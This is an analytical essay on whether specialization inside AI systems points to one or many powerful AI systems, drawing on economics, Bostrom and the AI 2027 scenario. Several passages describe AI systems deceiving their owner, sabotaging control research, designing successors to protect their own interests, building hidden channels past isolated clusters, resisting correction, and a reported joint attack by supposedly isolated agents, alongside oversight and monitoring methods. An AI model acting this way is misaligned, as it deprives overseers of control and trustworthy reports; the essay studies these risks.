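Their system has two main components. *Judges* are models or programs that each assess one quality of other models' answers, such as factual accuracy, legality or bias. *Routers* use these assessments, along with cost, speed and the user's preferences, to choose among thousands of existing models. Some routers predict in advance which model will do best, while others try models in turn until a judge accepts an answer.

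Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per question and a large one 10 cents, and a judge accepts 70% of the small model's answers and sends the other questions to the large model. The average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 10, or 4 cents, before paying for the judge. Quirke and colleagues cite a similar system, FrugalGPT, that was up to 2.4 times cheaper at similar quality. They also report that the quality of such a router is limited by the quality of its judge.

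They expect routing to change the market because people now stay with one general model for convenience. Using a better legal model means finding it, paying for another subscription and learning another interface. A router would find and pay for the right model through a single interface, so a small company would only need the best model in one field, and a large company could no longer win customers by being good enough at everything. They cite in support Friedrich Hayek's argument that no single mind can hold all of society's knowledge, and David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage.

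This argument is about independent systems, unlike much of the evidence for specialization. If the best contract model, the best chemistry model and the best tutoring model came from different companies, a neutral router would help all three survive. However, some of the evidence Quirke and colleagues cite for routing's performance comes from mixture-of-experts models, in which one developer owns the whole system. A company that owned both the small model and the large one could also get the 2.4-fold saving.

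They acknowledge that many specialist models will derive from large general ones, and say this strengthens their case because specialization gets more value out of the general models. Specialization may improve quality, but it does little to spread power, because a company that depends on fine-tuning another developer's model can lose access to the next version unless the developer publishes the weights.

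They also list the risk that orchestration might become centralized or be built into the most advanced AI systems. A company that ran the main router could favour its own models when deciding which suppliers received work. Quirke and colleagues think routers would have to publish honest rankings to keep their customers' trust. This would keep a router honest only if customers could compare it with others and switch, so the proposal needs competition among routers as well as among models. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor put a tool that users valued for its neutrality under the control of a model developer.

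### General capability in a network of agents

Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler's services as a precedent for patchwork AGI, their network of specialized agents. They write that the agents could form a *group agent*, as people do in a corporation, and that the group's aims may differ from those of its members. Alternatively, the agents could trade in a market, where prices coordinate them without a common aim. Both could happen at once, with fully automated firms trading with one another.

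A new orchestrator that is better at finding the right agent for each task could quite suddenly turn a loose network into a general system. The change could also happen gradually and without an orchestrator. The agents would not need very different underlying models. Tomašev and colleagues note that a scaffold designed for one field can make a model a specialist at the expense of its other abilities. A network of such specialists could run largely on one company's model.

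Tomašev and colleagues suggest detecting patchwork AGI by watching for networks that regularly solve many kinds of problems that no member can solve alone. They also suggest looking for an "intelligence core", a stable group of agents that communicate heavily with one another.

Suppose ten companies each own one agent, and a monitor that checks all ten agents and all 45 pairs finds only ordinary transactions. But four of the agents always work together, and can do things as a group that none could do alone. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes institutions for economies of AI agents, acknowledges this weakness in its own design. The design monitors single agents and pairs, but does not analyse the whole network for groups that may be consolidating. The four companies would still be legally separate owners, but in practice their agents might act as a single power.

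Tomašev and colleagues warn that a network of specialists may not stay balanced, because one group of agents could outcompete the rest of the market and use its resources to resist correction. They want limits that stop any agent, orchestrator, owner or group from gathering an outsized share of power and computing resources, possibly with taxes on excessive accumulation. They also want a register that links every agent, and any agents it helps to create, to its legal owner. Regulators could then count the owners in a market, since the number of agents does not show how many owners there are.

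These proposals would be unnecessary if specialization alone kept power dispersed. They also create a central point of control, because someone has to run the register and enforce the limits. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork AGI itself, could take control of this infrastructure and disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon.

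## Forecasts of one dominant AI that contain many specialized copies: AI 2027

Some forecasts of concentrated power also rely on an extensive division of labour. In the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), one company pulls ahead of its rivals by running hundreds of thousands of copies of its own model and organising them like a corporation.

The scenario has five authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they present it as one of many possible futures. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they estimate that AI is advancing at roughly 70–90% of the pace they described.

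### A corporation made of copies

The fictional company, OpenBrain, builds models mainly to speed up its own AI research. Its American rivals and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, start 3 to 9 months behind. The table follows OpenBrain's models through 2027. The third column compares the company's progress on algorithms with what its human researchers would achieve without AI.

| Month in the story | Copies | Speed of progress | How the copies work together |
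|---|---|---|---|
| March | 200,000 of Agent-3 | 4 times | OpenBrain begins training them in groups of about a thousand |
| June | 250,000 of Agent-3 | 10 times | They form a corporation with subdivisions and managers |
| September | 300,000 of Agent-4 | about 50 times | Staff speak of the whole group as "Agent-4" |
| November | 400,000 of Agent-5 | not given | A shared memory links them almost into a single mind |

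The first row shows how much the copies slow one another down. In March, they do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each running at 30 times human speed. Research goes only 4 times as fast because experiments still need scarce computing power and each additional coder contributes less than the one before.

The copies share their weights but do different jobs. Some copies of Agent-4 watch OpenBrain's network for intruders, others attack the network to find its weak points, and others fix them. OpenBrain also has to teach its models to cooperate, because large organisations of an earlier model, Agent-2, were not very effective. It gives a thousand copies a research problem and rewards them for the result they reach together. Moonshot's training, by contrast, changes only the lead agent.

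At this stage, the answer to each of the five tests of independence is OpenBrain. It controls the copies, trains them for its own research, and keeps the gains. It also decides whether a copy works alone, although a copy could do so.

### Where the leader's advantage comes from

In AI 2027, one company dominates because better models do more of the research, which produces better models. In August 2027, OpenBrain's AIs make its research on algorithms 25 times as fast, while DeepCent's make its research 10 times as fast. In one month, the gap between them therefore grows by 15 months' worth of ordinary research. The copies inside OpenBrain widen its lead over everyone outside, the opposite of what Sidney expected from modular AI.

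The loop favours whoever is already ahead, and the AI 2027 team chose the size of OpenBrain's lead partly for convenience. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says OpenAI was probably ahead when the team started writing in early 2024. The race looked closer by the time they published, but changing one part of a detailed story would have meant changing much of the rest. He now thinks a close race is more likely, and that the team might have foreseen it if they had guessed that no single company would hold most of the computing power. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the lead among the top American companies at between zero and two months.

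Lifland expects a close race to leave more centres of power that can check one another, since different companies would write the rules their models follow. But he thinks a government could undo this by favouring one company, which could then crush competitors whose models are nearly as good. Steven Veld, who worked with Lifland's team, explored a closer race in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, which has three dominant companies in the United States alone. Lifland's reasons for expecting one leader or several concern computing power and government support, not how each company divides work among its copies.

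Both of the scenario's endings reduce the number of powers further. In one, the American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which has no rival and eventually kills almost all of humanity. In the other, the American president shuts down the most advanced projects of five trailing companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

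### Many parts under one authority

Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows for this kind of internal variety. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the single agency at the top of such a world as able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. Bostrom adds that a singleton "need not be monolithic". Like a liberal democracy, it could contain many independent agents with different goals.

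Whether a world order is a singleton depends on whether anyone within reach can defy its highest authority. By Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies existed in space. Sidney's specialists scattered across the solar system would therefore end a singleton only if some of them escaped the central authority. If they all remained under it, the singleton would just become more varied internally.

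A singleton might create such variety on purpose. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent machine could use evolutionary methods to make its parts more diverse. A good singleton might also maintain an "ecology of different societies" so that one region's mistakes would not ruin the others. A unipolar world could therefore contain an ecology of specialized AI systems.

Separate agents can also form a singleton without one conquering the others. For example, Bostrom would count advanced cultures that all come to hold fundamentally the same values as a single agency in a broad sense. AI systems that start out with separate owners could therefore still end up as one power. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, though he called the question open.

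In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom introduced a separate idea, *collective superintelligence*. This is a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing system. These intellects can be loosely connected, like scientists who read one another's papers, or so tightly connected that they amount to one mind.

A singleton is defined by who has the final say, while a collective superintelligence is defined by what the group can do. OpenBrain's copies, which have one owner, and the patchwork of Tomašev and colleagues, which has many, could both become collective superintelligences.

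### One owner, several wills

Copies of a model might come to pursue different goals even if they have the same owner, because different work and further training make them less alike. Similar divisions occur within a single government, where the defence and finance ministries fight over the budget and officials sometimes protect their own departments at the country's expense.

This is the best argument that division of labour inside one system could affect the number of powerful systems. If groups of copies developed different goals and could resist their owner and one another, one company's data centre might contain several powerful systems, even if nobody sold anything or founded a rival company.

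*AI 2027* replies to this objection in a footnote. Kokotajlo and colleagues treat Agent-4 as one agent because they expect its copies to be much more alike than the members of any human organisation, with fewer factions. Individual copies do not mind being shut down, since that happens constantly during their work.

This is an assumption about future models, and other details of the story make it less convincing. Medium-sized subdivisions do try to preserve themselves and expand their influence, as human bureaucracies do. In two months, the copies live through about ten years of their own history, as ideas spread and change among them. By mid-2028, Agent-5's copies have been running for six months at about 200 times human speed, or about a century of their own time. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that institutions and ideologies could rise and fall among the copies in that time, but their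 story still treats the whole group as one agent.

The copies stay united largely because they share a memory. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's overseers lock that memory. Half a million copies of Agent-4 then have to write to one another in English on an office messaging service, where weaker models read everything. The overseers also isolate older versions of Agent-4 and question each one about its research. They all give the same excuse, that the work is too complicated for humans, but contradict one another when the questions become more detailed.

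In this story, copies with the same training can choose the same simple strategy without communicating, but they need to communicate to agree on a complicated plan. This mechanism is plausible and testable, but a fictional scene is not evidence that real models would behave this way.

In a clearer example from the scenario, OpenBrain owns two models with different training and different goals, rather than copies of one model. It uses Agent-3 to test Agent-4, and Agent-3 finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research on how to control Agent-4. Agent-4 also opposes OpenBrain. The company orders a new model that will follow its rules, but Agent-4 designs that model, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests.

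### How copies behave in experiments

Real copies of one model do not always cooperate. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) with groups of agents that all ran on the same model. The agents played a game in which one player can give up resources so that another receives a larger amount. Over successive generations, groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than groups running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which earned more than groups running on GPT-4o. Results also varied between runs with the same model.

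Copies can also reach agreement without a leader. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli rewarded pairs of agents for choosing the same name from a list. Whole populations settled on one name, although no agent could see the whole group. A large enough minority that always chose a different name could then make the others switch. A faction of copies might therefore take over the group instead of breaking away from it.

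These agents played short, simple games and remembered little beyond their recent rounds. The experiments show that contact between copies can produce shared habits, and that chance can produce different ones. They do not show whether copies that spend months on different jobs would develop lasting aims of their own.

Evidence about mistakes suggests that models are similar to one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Copies of one model probably share even more of their errors. But sharing faults does not make copies work well together. The six Claude Haiku agents in the simulated settlement all worried about who owned the fields, and this shared habit hindered their work.

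Agents that share an owner can also cooperate in ways the owner did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined a single attack in July.

### How to recognise a split

Suppose two groups of copies disagree about which of two research projects should get more computing power. They may know different things. The owner can check by giving each group the other's records and asking again. If the groups now agree, the dispute was about information. Otherwise, their aims may differ, and the owner could check whether they also keep disagreeing about other decisions after sharing records.

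The groups would not be independent even if they had different aims, because the owner could end the disagreement by loading the same weights and memories onto every machine. The five tests suggest what an observer would see if the owner could no longer do this.

| Independence test | Sign that a group of copies has become independent |
|---|---|
| Who controls it? | It blocks changes to its weights or instructions, and no other group can give it orders. |
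| What was it trained for? | It chooses its own training, or trains successors to pursue its aims. |
| Does it work alone? | It keeps running on computers that the owner cannot switch off. |
| Can it leave? | It withholds its work from the other copies, or offers it to outsiders. |
| Who gets the gain? | It keeps what it earns and demands something in return for its help. |

A single sign would be weak evidence, because a software fault can also make copies ignore an instruction or stop sharing files. Bargaining would be stronger evidence. If one group repeatedly refused to help another until it received more computing power, and the owner could not overrule it, the two groups would be dealing with each other much as OpenAI and SpaceX did over Cursor.

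If all the copies disobey their owner together, they are still one AI system. When Agent-4 deceives OpenBrain, for example, the company loses control of the system, which now has aims that OpenBrain did not choose, but the copies still act together.

The size of a breakaway group also matters. OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. An escaped copy would be an independent system, but it would hardly rival a company with hundreds of thousands of copies. The world would become multipolar only if the breakaway group could obtain and defend comparable computing power.

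Systems that look separate can also be part of one collective. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gives government officials their own small clusters of Agent-5, which run on separate, highly secure computers and are specially trained to keep secrets. But Agent-5 has built hidden ways for the clusters to pass important secrets to the other copies, so the clusters still serve the same collective.

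## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In *AI 2027*, the government's clusters of Agent-5 look like separate systems but serve one collective. Real systems can also look more separate than they are, so the table applies the same five independence tests to one part of each of five systems. The last row describes OpenBrain's copies before they start to deceive the company.

| Part | Who controls it? | What did its owner train it for? | Does it work alone? | Can it leave? | Who gets the gain? |
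|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert in DeepSeek-V3 | Whoever runs that copy of the model | Predicting text as part of the whole | No | No | The operator |
| A subagent in Anthropic's research system | Anthropic | General use, including as a product | Yes | No | Anthropic |
| An expert in FlexOlmo | Its owner during training, then the operator | Its owner's data, alongside a fixed public model | Only with the public model | Partly, if everyone with a copy deletes it | Open to bargaining |
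| A model in Perplexity Computer | Its developer sets the weights, Perplexity the tasks | Customers in general | Yes | Yes, within its contract | Developer and Perplexity, through the price |
| A copy of Agent-3 in *AI 2027* | OpenBrain | OpenBrain's own research | It could | No | OpenBrain |

Every system in the table divides its work among parts, but the owners of those parts range from a single company to a group of rivals. Whether a part can leave and who keeps the gain vary with who controls the part. Where one company controls a part, the part cannot leave and the company keeps the gain. FlexOlmo's experts fall in between on all three points.

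In these cases, whether a part can work alone does not determine whether it can leave the system or have a separate owner. Anthropic's subagents and OpenBrain's copies are complete models that could do useful work elsewhere, but they cannot leave. A FlexOlmo expert does nothing without the public model, but a hospital could still own one.

Claude models appear in two rows of the table because Anthropic uses them as subagents and Perplexity buys their services. They have much the same abilities in both places. They are internal parts at Anthropic and outside suppliers to Perplexity because of an arrangement between companies, which examining the models would not reveal.

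Neither the number of parts nor how narrow their jobs are predicts how many owners there are. Five cases, one of them fictional, are too few to establish a trend, but they show that specialization occurs under very different kinds of ownership.

### Internal specialization as evidence

An observation supports one forecast over another only if it is more likely when that forecast is true. Bayes' rule puts this in numbers:

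new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation in a multipolar world ÷ chance of it in a unipolar world)

Suppose a forecaster considers the two worlds equally likely and then learns that advanced AI systems divide work among their parts. If such systems had a 95% chance of appearing in each world, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95, or 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 1.

The two chances are probably close. Experts let a developer add parameters with little extra computation per token, and subagents provide speed and fresh context windows. A company without rivals would still pay for chips and electricity and want answers sooner.

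Someone could argue that the chances differ, though, because competition forces developers to cut costs, while a dominant developer might accept some waste to keep an undivided system that its staff find easier to supervise. If that lowers the chance in a unipolar world to 80%, the ratio is about 1.19 and the probability of a multipolar world rises from 50% to about 54%. The table shows how large the difference must be to change a forecast substantially.

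| Chance of internal specialization in a multipolar world | Chance in a unipolar world | Probability of a multipolar world, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 95% | 80% | 54% |
| 95% | 50% | 66% |
| 95% | 24% | 80% |

To reach 80%, the forecaster would have to believe that a dominant developer would leave its systems undivided about three times out of four, which is hard to defend when the savings are so large.

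All these percentages are invented, because nobody has observed a unipolar AI world. Every existing modular system was built while there were several leading developers, so an estimate for a unipolar world has to be based on what a dominant owner would want.

More examples of modular systems add little evidence, because their developers all respond to the same chip prices and context-window limits. Once the forecaster knows that dividing the work saves money, the next modular model is almost as likely in one world as in the other. Treating ten new models as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would raise the probability from 50% to about 85%, which is too high.

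### Coase's question

If specialization does not decide who owns the parts, something else must. Economists have studied the same problem in companies since Coase (1937) asked in *The Nature of the Firm* why firms exist.

Economists of the time said that prices coordinate the economy. Higher prices draw workers and machines to the uses where they are worth more. Coase pointed out that this does not describe the inside of a firm, where a worker moves from one department to another because a manager orders it. Firms and markets are therefore alternative ways to coordinate the same work.

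Some economists, including Maurice Dobb, explained firms by the division of labour. They thought that something has to integrate the work of specialists, or the economy would fall into chaos, and that the firm does this. Coase replied that prices already integrate specialists, so the question is why managers replace prices in some cases and not in others. His reply also counts against the inference from modularity that specialists must be independent, which is the reverse of Dobb's mistake of concluding that someone must direct them.

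Coase's answer was that using a market costs something. A buyer has to find out the relevant prices and then negotiate a contract for each exchange. Long contracts save some of that effort, but a buyer often cannot say far in advance exactly what it will need. An employment contract solves this by setting only the limits within which the worker will follow instructions, so the employer can fill in the details later. Anthropic's subagents allow the same kind of flexibility, since the lead agent can decide during a task what to ask of the next one.

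Coase then asked why one big firm does not produce everything. He answered that managers become less effective as they take on more, and make more mistakes about where each resource is worth most. These problems grow as the work spreads over a wider area, the tasks become less alike and prices become more likely to change. So a firm expands until organising one more transaction itself would cost as much as buying in the market, or as much as another firm would spend to organise it.

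To see what happens when a new technology changes these costs, suppose a company needs 50 tasks done. Organising the first task internally costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents and so on, because each extra task adds to the managers' burden. Buying any task from outside adds 20 cents to its price. The company organises 20 tasks itself and buys the other 30.

| Change in costs | Tasks organised inside | Tasks bought outside |
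|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 |
| Market costs fall by half | 10 | 40 |
| Internal costs fall by half | 40 | 10 |
| Both fall by half | 20 | 30 |

Coase expected the telephone to make firms larger, because it lowers the cost of managing people at a distance. In a footnote, he added that most inventions change both the cost of managing people and the cost of trading in the market, so the telephone would make firms smaller if it helped buyers and sellers more than managers. Communication has become much cheaper since then, but the economy has not turned into networks of tiny contractors.

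Governments can shift the boundary too. Coase observed that a sales tax falls on exchanges between firms but not on the same exchanges within one, which encourages firms to grow. Rules for AI could have a similar effect. If a government required audits of dealings between agents with different owners, but not between agents with the same owner, developers would have a reason to own all the agents, however specialized they were.

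### Why AI agents could make firms smaller

AI agents can lower the costs that Coase identified. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) lists learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance as tasks that agents could perform at very low cost. For example, an agent could request dozens of quotes at once and keep checking on the chosen supplier, which few employees have time to do. Companies would then buy more of what they now make themselves.

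*Going Headless?* (2026) applies this to companies that sell AI for a particular field, such as law or accounting. A customer can build its own system, buy a finished one, or assemble components from several providers. Assembly used to cost more than the premium for a finished product, because someone had to connect the components and handle errors. If agents do that work cheaply, customers will pay less for the parts that agents can easily assemble, and the seller will keep only the parts that remain difficult.

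Klein and Wieczorek give the most explicit model of this change in *The Headless Firm* (2026). They founded a company that builds infrastructure for such a market, so they have an interest in the result. If every component connects directly to every other, 10 components need 45 connections and 100 need 4,950. If each component connects once to a shared communication standard, 100 components need only 100 connections, which would make large collections of small specialists affordable.

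Klein and Wieczorek's model requires the effort of checking the work to grow more slowly than the number of providers in a task. If it grew with the square root, a task with 16 providers would take 4 times as much effort to check as a task with one. But if the checker had to compare every pair of providers' work, 16 providers would need 120 comparisons, and the saving on connections would matter much less. Such comparisons are likely to be needed when providers' results affect one another, which is also why teams of agents did badly at planning in Minecraft.

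They also give a reason, independent of connection costs, for specialists to have separate owners. In fields like medicine and law, knowledge changes so quickly that a company would constantly have to rewrite its own tools. An outside specialist can spread that expense over many clients. This is a better argument than the general claim that specialization is worthwhile, because it explains why the specialist needs other customers. It is weaker where one AI company already serves most of the potential clients, since that company can spread the expense too.

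Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that "the same logic cuts both ways", since AI can also automate monitoring and reporting within a large firm. But they argue that complexity still slows innovation in large firms and makes it harder to keep everyone's aims aligned. They say the market could centralize again, for example if the shared standard became a proprietary gateway or legal liability collected in one place. They also expect that the companies supplying models and computing could become dominant while the businesses that use them fragment.

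This last possibility matters a lot for forecasts about AI. A thousand new accounting firms would make the economy less concentrated, but if they all rented one developer's model, they would still be using only one powerful AI system.

### Why AI agents could make firms larger

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) start from the limits on human firms. People communicate slowly and know more than they can explain, and many would rather not work, so employers have to supervise them. AI agents might share information almost instantly, and developers might train them not to shirk. But Hadfield and Koh warn that developers cannot be sure what goals their agents pursue, so training may not prevent shirking.

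Hadfield and Koh also describe a cycle that could favour the largest firm. Agents produce training data as they work, the firm uses the data to improve them, and every copy receives the improvement at once. A firm with more agents would collect more data and improve its agents faster. AI could also make it cheaper for one firm to keep many unrelated skills. Hadfield and Koh cite an economic model in which this causes a sudden change from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. They add that a large firm does not necessarily have power over its market.

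Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate two kinds of improvement in AI. *Competence* is skill at tasks such as coding or writing. *Coordination* is the ability to work well with others, and it determines how productivity changes as a firm grows. In their illustrative example, the output of each worker in a firm of m workers is:

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m ÷ (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

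Here L is the team's competence and y is its average coordination. The middle term represents the gains from dividing the work, which rise quickly at first and then level off. The last term represents the burden of coordinating with more colleagues, as long as y is below 1. Output per worker peaks when the firm reaches its best size:

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − y) − 1

A coordination score of 0.75, the value for most people in the example, gives a best firm size of 6 workers. A score of 0.90 gives about 16, and 0.97 gives about 57. At 1 or above there is no best size, because each added worker raises everyone's output. Competence does not appear in this formula, so the best size stays the same if agents only become better at their tasks.

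In the example, six coders each score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and six writers score the reverse. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills, which drops sharply if either skill is weak. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers has 5. The best arrangement is two firms, each a mixed team of six, which together produce 165.3 units, compared with 158.9 for one team of twelve.

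If everyone's coordination rises from 0.75 to 0.90 and nothing else changes, the same formula gives about 221 units for two firms of six together and about 234 for one firm of twelve. The coders and writers are as specialized as before and gain just as much from combining their skills, but now they produce more in a single firm. This is probably the clearest demonstration that the gain from specialization does not determine the number of owners.

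In the model, when AI's coordination score passes 1, a market with enough demand ends up with one giant AI firm. Smaller markets can still support firms made up of people, or of people and AI, because a giant firm cannot sell enough there to use its advantage. Imas and colleagues stress that these scenarios follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts. They chose the formula for illustration, and whether AI can reach a coordination score of 1 is an open empirical question.

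Current agents seem to be well below it. Imas and colleagues cite the drops in performance that Kim, Gu and colleagues measured on sequential planning. They also cite a September 2026 interview in which OpenAI's Noam Brown attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents. Better coordination would remove this limit on firm size, but it could also help agents from different companies work together. The model applies the improvement only within the firm and leaves out the costs of trading between firms, so it covers only half of the comparison Coase proposed.

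### Costs that ownership adds

Dividing work among agents has drawbacks even when one company owns them all. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) calls these drawbacks *contextual transaction cost*. They include the tokens and time spent on handovers, details lost in summaries, gradual changes in meaning as agents pass work along, and the effort of checking and governing the result. Dividing the work is worthwhile only when the gains from specialization, parallel search and diversity outweigh these drawbacks and the cost of computing.

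Separate ownership makes several of these problems worse. Within Anthropic's system, the scaffold can give one agent's entire context to another. But an agent working for a hospital may have to remove patients' details before it sends anything to an outside supplier, and the supplier may refuse to reveal how it reached its answer. The buyer also has less power to redirect the work, because a contractor may want new terms before taking on a different job, while a manager can reassign an employee the same afternoon.

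Outside suppliers therefore have their best chance where the buyer can describe the job precisely and check the result easily, as with code that must pass a fixed set of tests. Original research suits them poorly, because neither side can say beforehand what the result should be and half-finished ideas are hard to pass to an outsider.

Someone also has to answer for the result. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) distinguishes who can produce an output most cheaply from who can defend it. An outside agent might assess loans more cheaply than a bank's own staff. But if a customer challenges a refusal, the bank has to explain a decision that involved several companies' systems, so it might pay more to keep that part of the work under its own control.

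### Whether trade could turn many systems into one

The parts of a centralized system may be able to specialize further than independent systems can. A mature human red blood cell has no nucleus and cannot divide. It carries oxygen well because the rest of the body feeds, protects and replaces it. A bacterium has to do all these things for itself, so it cannot give up as many functions. The same is true of the plankton in Sidney's ecological comparison, since each species must feed and reproduce without help from a larger body.

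Independent AI companies face a similar constraint, because a company that sells a translation model also has to find customers, bill them, protect its weights and deal with badly worded requests. A translation component inside a larger company needs none of these abilities. The deepest specialization should therefore appear where a single owner provides everything else, as in DeepSeek-V3.

If this is right, extreme specialization inside a system is slight evidence against a multipolar world. If the earlier percentages are reversed, so that such specialization has an 80% chance of appearing in a multipolar world and a 95% chance in a unipolar one, observing it lowers the probability of a multipolar world from 50% to about 46%. This shift is also too small to support a forecast.

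Trade could have a stronger effect over time. People exchange ideas slowly through language, so each person needs a broad set of abilities. AI systems might exchange memories, vectors or trained components directly. As this became easier, a system could rely on others for more of its thinking, including planning and memory, and keep only the abilities it was best at.

Comparative advantage is the reason to expect such specialization, and the forecast of many coexisting AI systems is based on the same economic idea. But if every system depended on the others for almost everything, none could easily leave or refuse to cooperate. The collection might then act as a single system, even if its parts had thousands of legal owners. Something similar happened when cells formed bodies that could support themselves, and the individual cells lost that ability.

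This possibility also weakens the contrast between a giant firm, where one company organises all the specialists, and a perfectly efficient market, where thousands of companies cooperate so smoothly that their decisions become closely linked. An outsider might see little difference between the two.

The argument requires the owners to stop having important disagreements, and easy communication does not guarantee that. OpenAI and Cursor could exchange text easily, but they still fell out over the conduct of Cursor's new owner. Easier communication might even help an owner replace a partner it distrusts. Systems could also remain self-sufficient, or keep different strengths that let each exploit the others' weaknesses, in which case any system that became too common would attract rivals.

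Distance would limit a merger as well. Light takes about eight minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth, so a system spread over the inner planets could still make slow decisions as a whole but would have to leave quick ones to its parts.

### Better reasons to expect several powers for a while

Even if the forecast of eventual merger is right, a long multipolar period could come first. The better arguments for such a period are about the race between developers, and they would be just as strong if every developer built a single undivided model.

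A developer that uses AI to improve its own AI can pull away from its rivals only if it completes several rounds of improvement before they catch up. Suppose each round takes four months, because the developer has to train a new model, and its closest rival is two months behind. The rival would start its first round before the leader had finished one. With a two-year lead, the leader could finish six rounds before the rival started.

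The returns from each round also matter. So far, each equal reduction in a language model's prediction error has required multiplying the computing power used in training. If each doubling adds one point of ability, a leader with twice its rival's computing power is one point ahead, and it stays one point ahead if both increase their computing power eightfold. *AI 2027* assumes a much stronger effect, in which the leader's faster research keeps widening its lead.

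A leading AI would also have to turn its abilities into power over others before they responded. It might sabotage rival laboratories through cyberattacks, which could work within weeks, but winning elections or buying up the world's chips would probably take years. The weaker powers could also combine against it. If one system had 40% of all AI computing power and three others had 20% each, the leader could defeat any one of them, but the three together would outmatch it.

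These arguments favour several powers over the medium term, but they are uncertain. AI might discover ways to improve without training a new model, which would shorten each round of improvement from months to days. A small lead could also grow steadily if larger systems gained resources faster, and a coalition can fall apart.

The long term may be different because a singleton, once established, would be very hard to undo. If a singleton had a 1% chance of forming each decade and could never be undone, the probability that one had formed would be about 10% after a century and 63% after a thousand years. If the chance started at 1% and halved every decade, the total probability would never exceed 2%. So the long-term outcome depends on whether the risk of a takeover falls as the powers become established.

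### Can one system explore as well as many?

If AI solves the problems of communication and conflicting aims that now limit large organisations, many independent systems might still have two advantages over a single central system. They might have local information that the central system could not collect, and they might try a wider range of ideas.

Local knowledge seems the easier of the two for one system to match. Hayek's argument against central planning concerned people, who cannot report everything they know. A system with sensors everywhere and fast connections could collect far more, and some large internet companies already plan a great deal of economic activity centrally. Some knowledge would still change too fast to transmit, but a subordinate part of the system could act on it locally.

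A single system can also imitate some kinds of exploration. Evolution relies largely on random variation, which is easy to produce on a computer. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, by having a league of agents compete. The agents developed varied strategies even though one company owned them all and designed the contest. A central system could also avoid the duplicated work of independent inventors who unknowingly pursue the same idea.

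Exploration guided by conviction is harder for a single system to imitate. An entrepreneur may spend years on an idea that almost everyone considers bad, and large companies often struggle to support such projects, especially when success would damage their main business. Some of this difficulty comes from selfish motives that better-aligned AI might lack. But a system without selfish parts could still make the same mistake everywhere, because its beliefs would determine both which ideas it tried and how it judged the results. If one authority had funded all research on stomach ulcers and trusted the early evidence that acid caused them, the bacterial explanation might have come much later.

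A central system could reduce this risk by using several evaluators with different standards and reserving some resources for ideas it expects to fail. This works only if the central system cannot cancel those projects at will. But if it gives an evaluator a protected budget and the right to ignore its orders, that evaluator begins to meet the independence tests on control and leaving. To explore as well as many systems do, a single system might therefore have to become somewhat like several separate ones.

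Nobody knows whether a singleton could strike this balance without suppressing new ideas or breaking apart. More powerful technology would probably make it easier, but a system cannot easily discover which of its own assumptions are wrong. If many independent systems proved better at this, a multipolar world would have a lasting advantage. The advantage would come from independent judgement, which specialists under one owner might not have.

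### When internal specialization would bear on the number of systems

Specialization inside one AI system can be useful evidence about how many powerful systems there will be if there are also signs that the parts could have separate owners. Companies would have to sell the parts separately, the parts would have to work on their own, and outsiders would have to be able to replace them.

A part that is sold separately has value to buyers outside the system that contains it. Nobody sells an expert from layer 20 of DeepSeek-V3, while Anthropic sells access to the models it uses as subagents. But separate sales alone are weak evidence about how many powerful AI systems there will be, because one company can sell a hundred parts. The evidence is stronger when different companies sell the parts to their own customers.

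The owner of a part that cannot work alone has little bargaining power. The health version that researchers extracted from EMO could work alone. A FlexOlmo expert could too, in practice, as long as anyone could get the public model for free. If the owner of that model stopped releasing new versions, data owners could still use the old one, but their experts would gradually fall behind.

Replacement by outsiders is the most informative condition because it shows what a system's owner chooses when it has an alternative. A company with no model of its own must buy from others, so Perplexity's many suppliers are weak evidence about whether buying is better than making. The evidence would be much stronger if Anthropic, which can use Claude for every subagent, regularly paid other companies for research subagents because they worked better or cost less. If several leading developers did the same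 through several generations of models, that would suggest outside specialists have an advantage that owners cannot easily copy.

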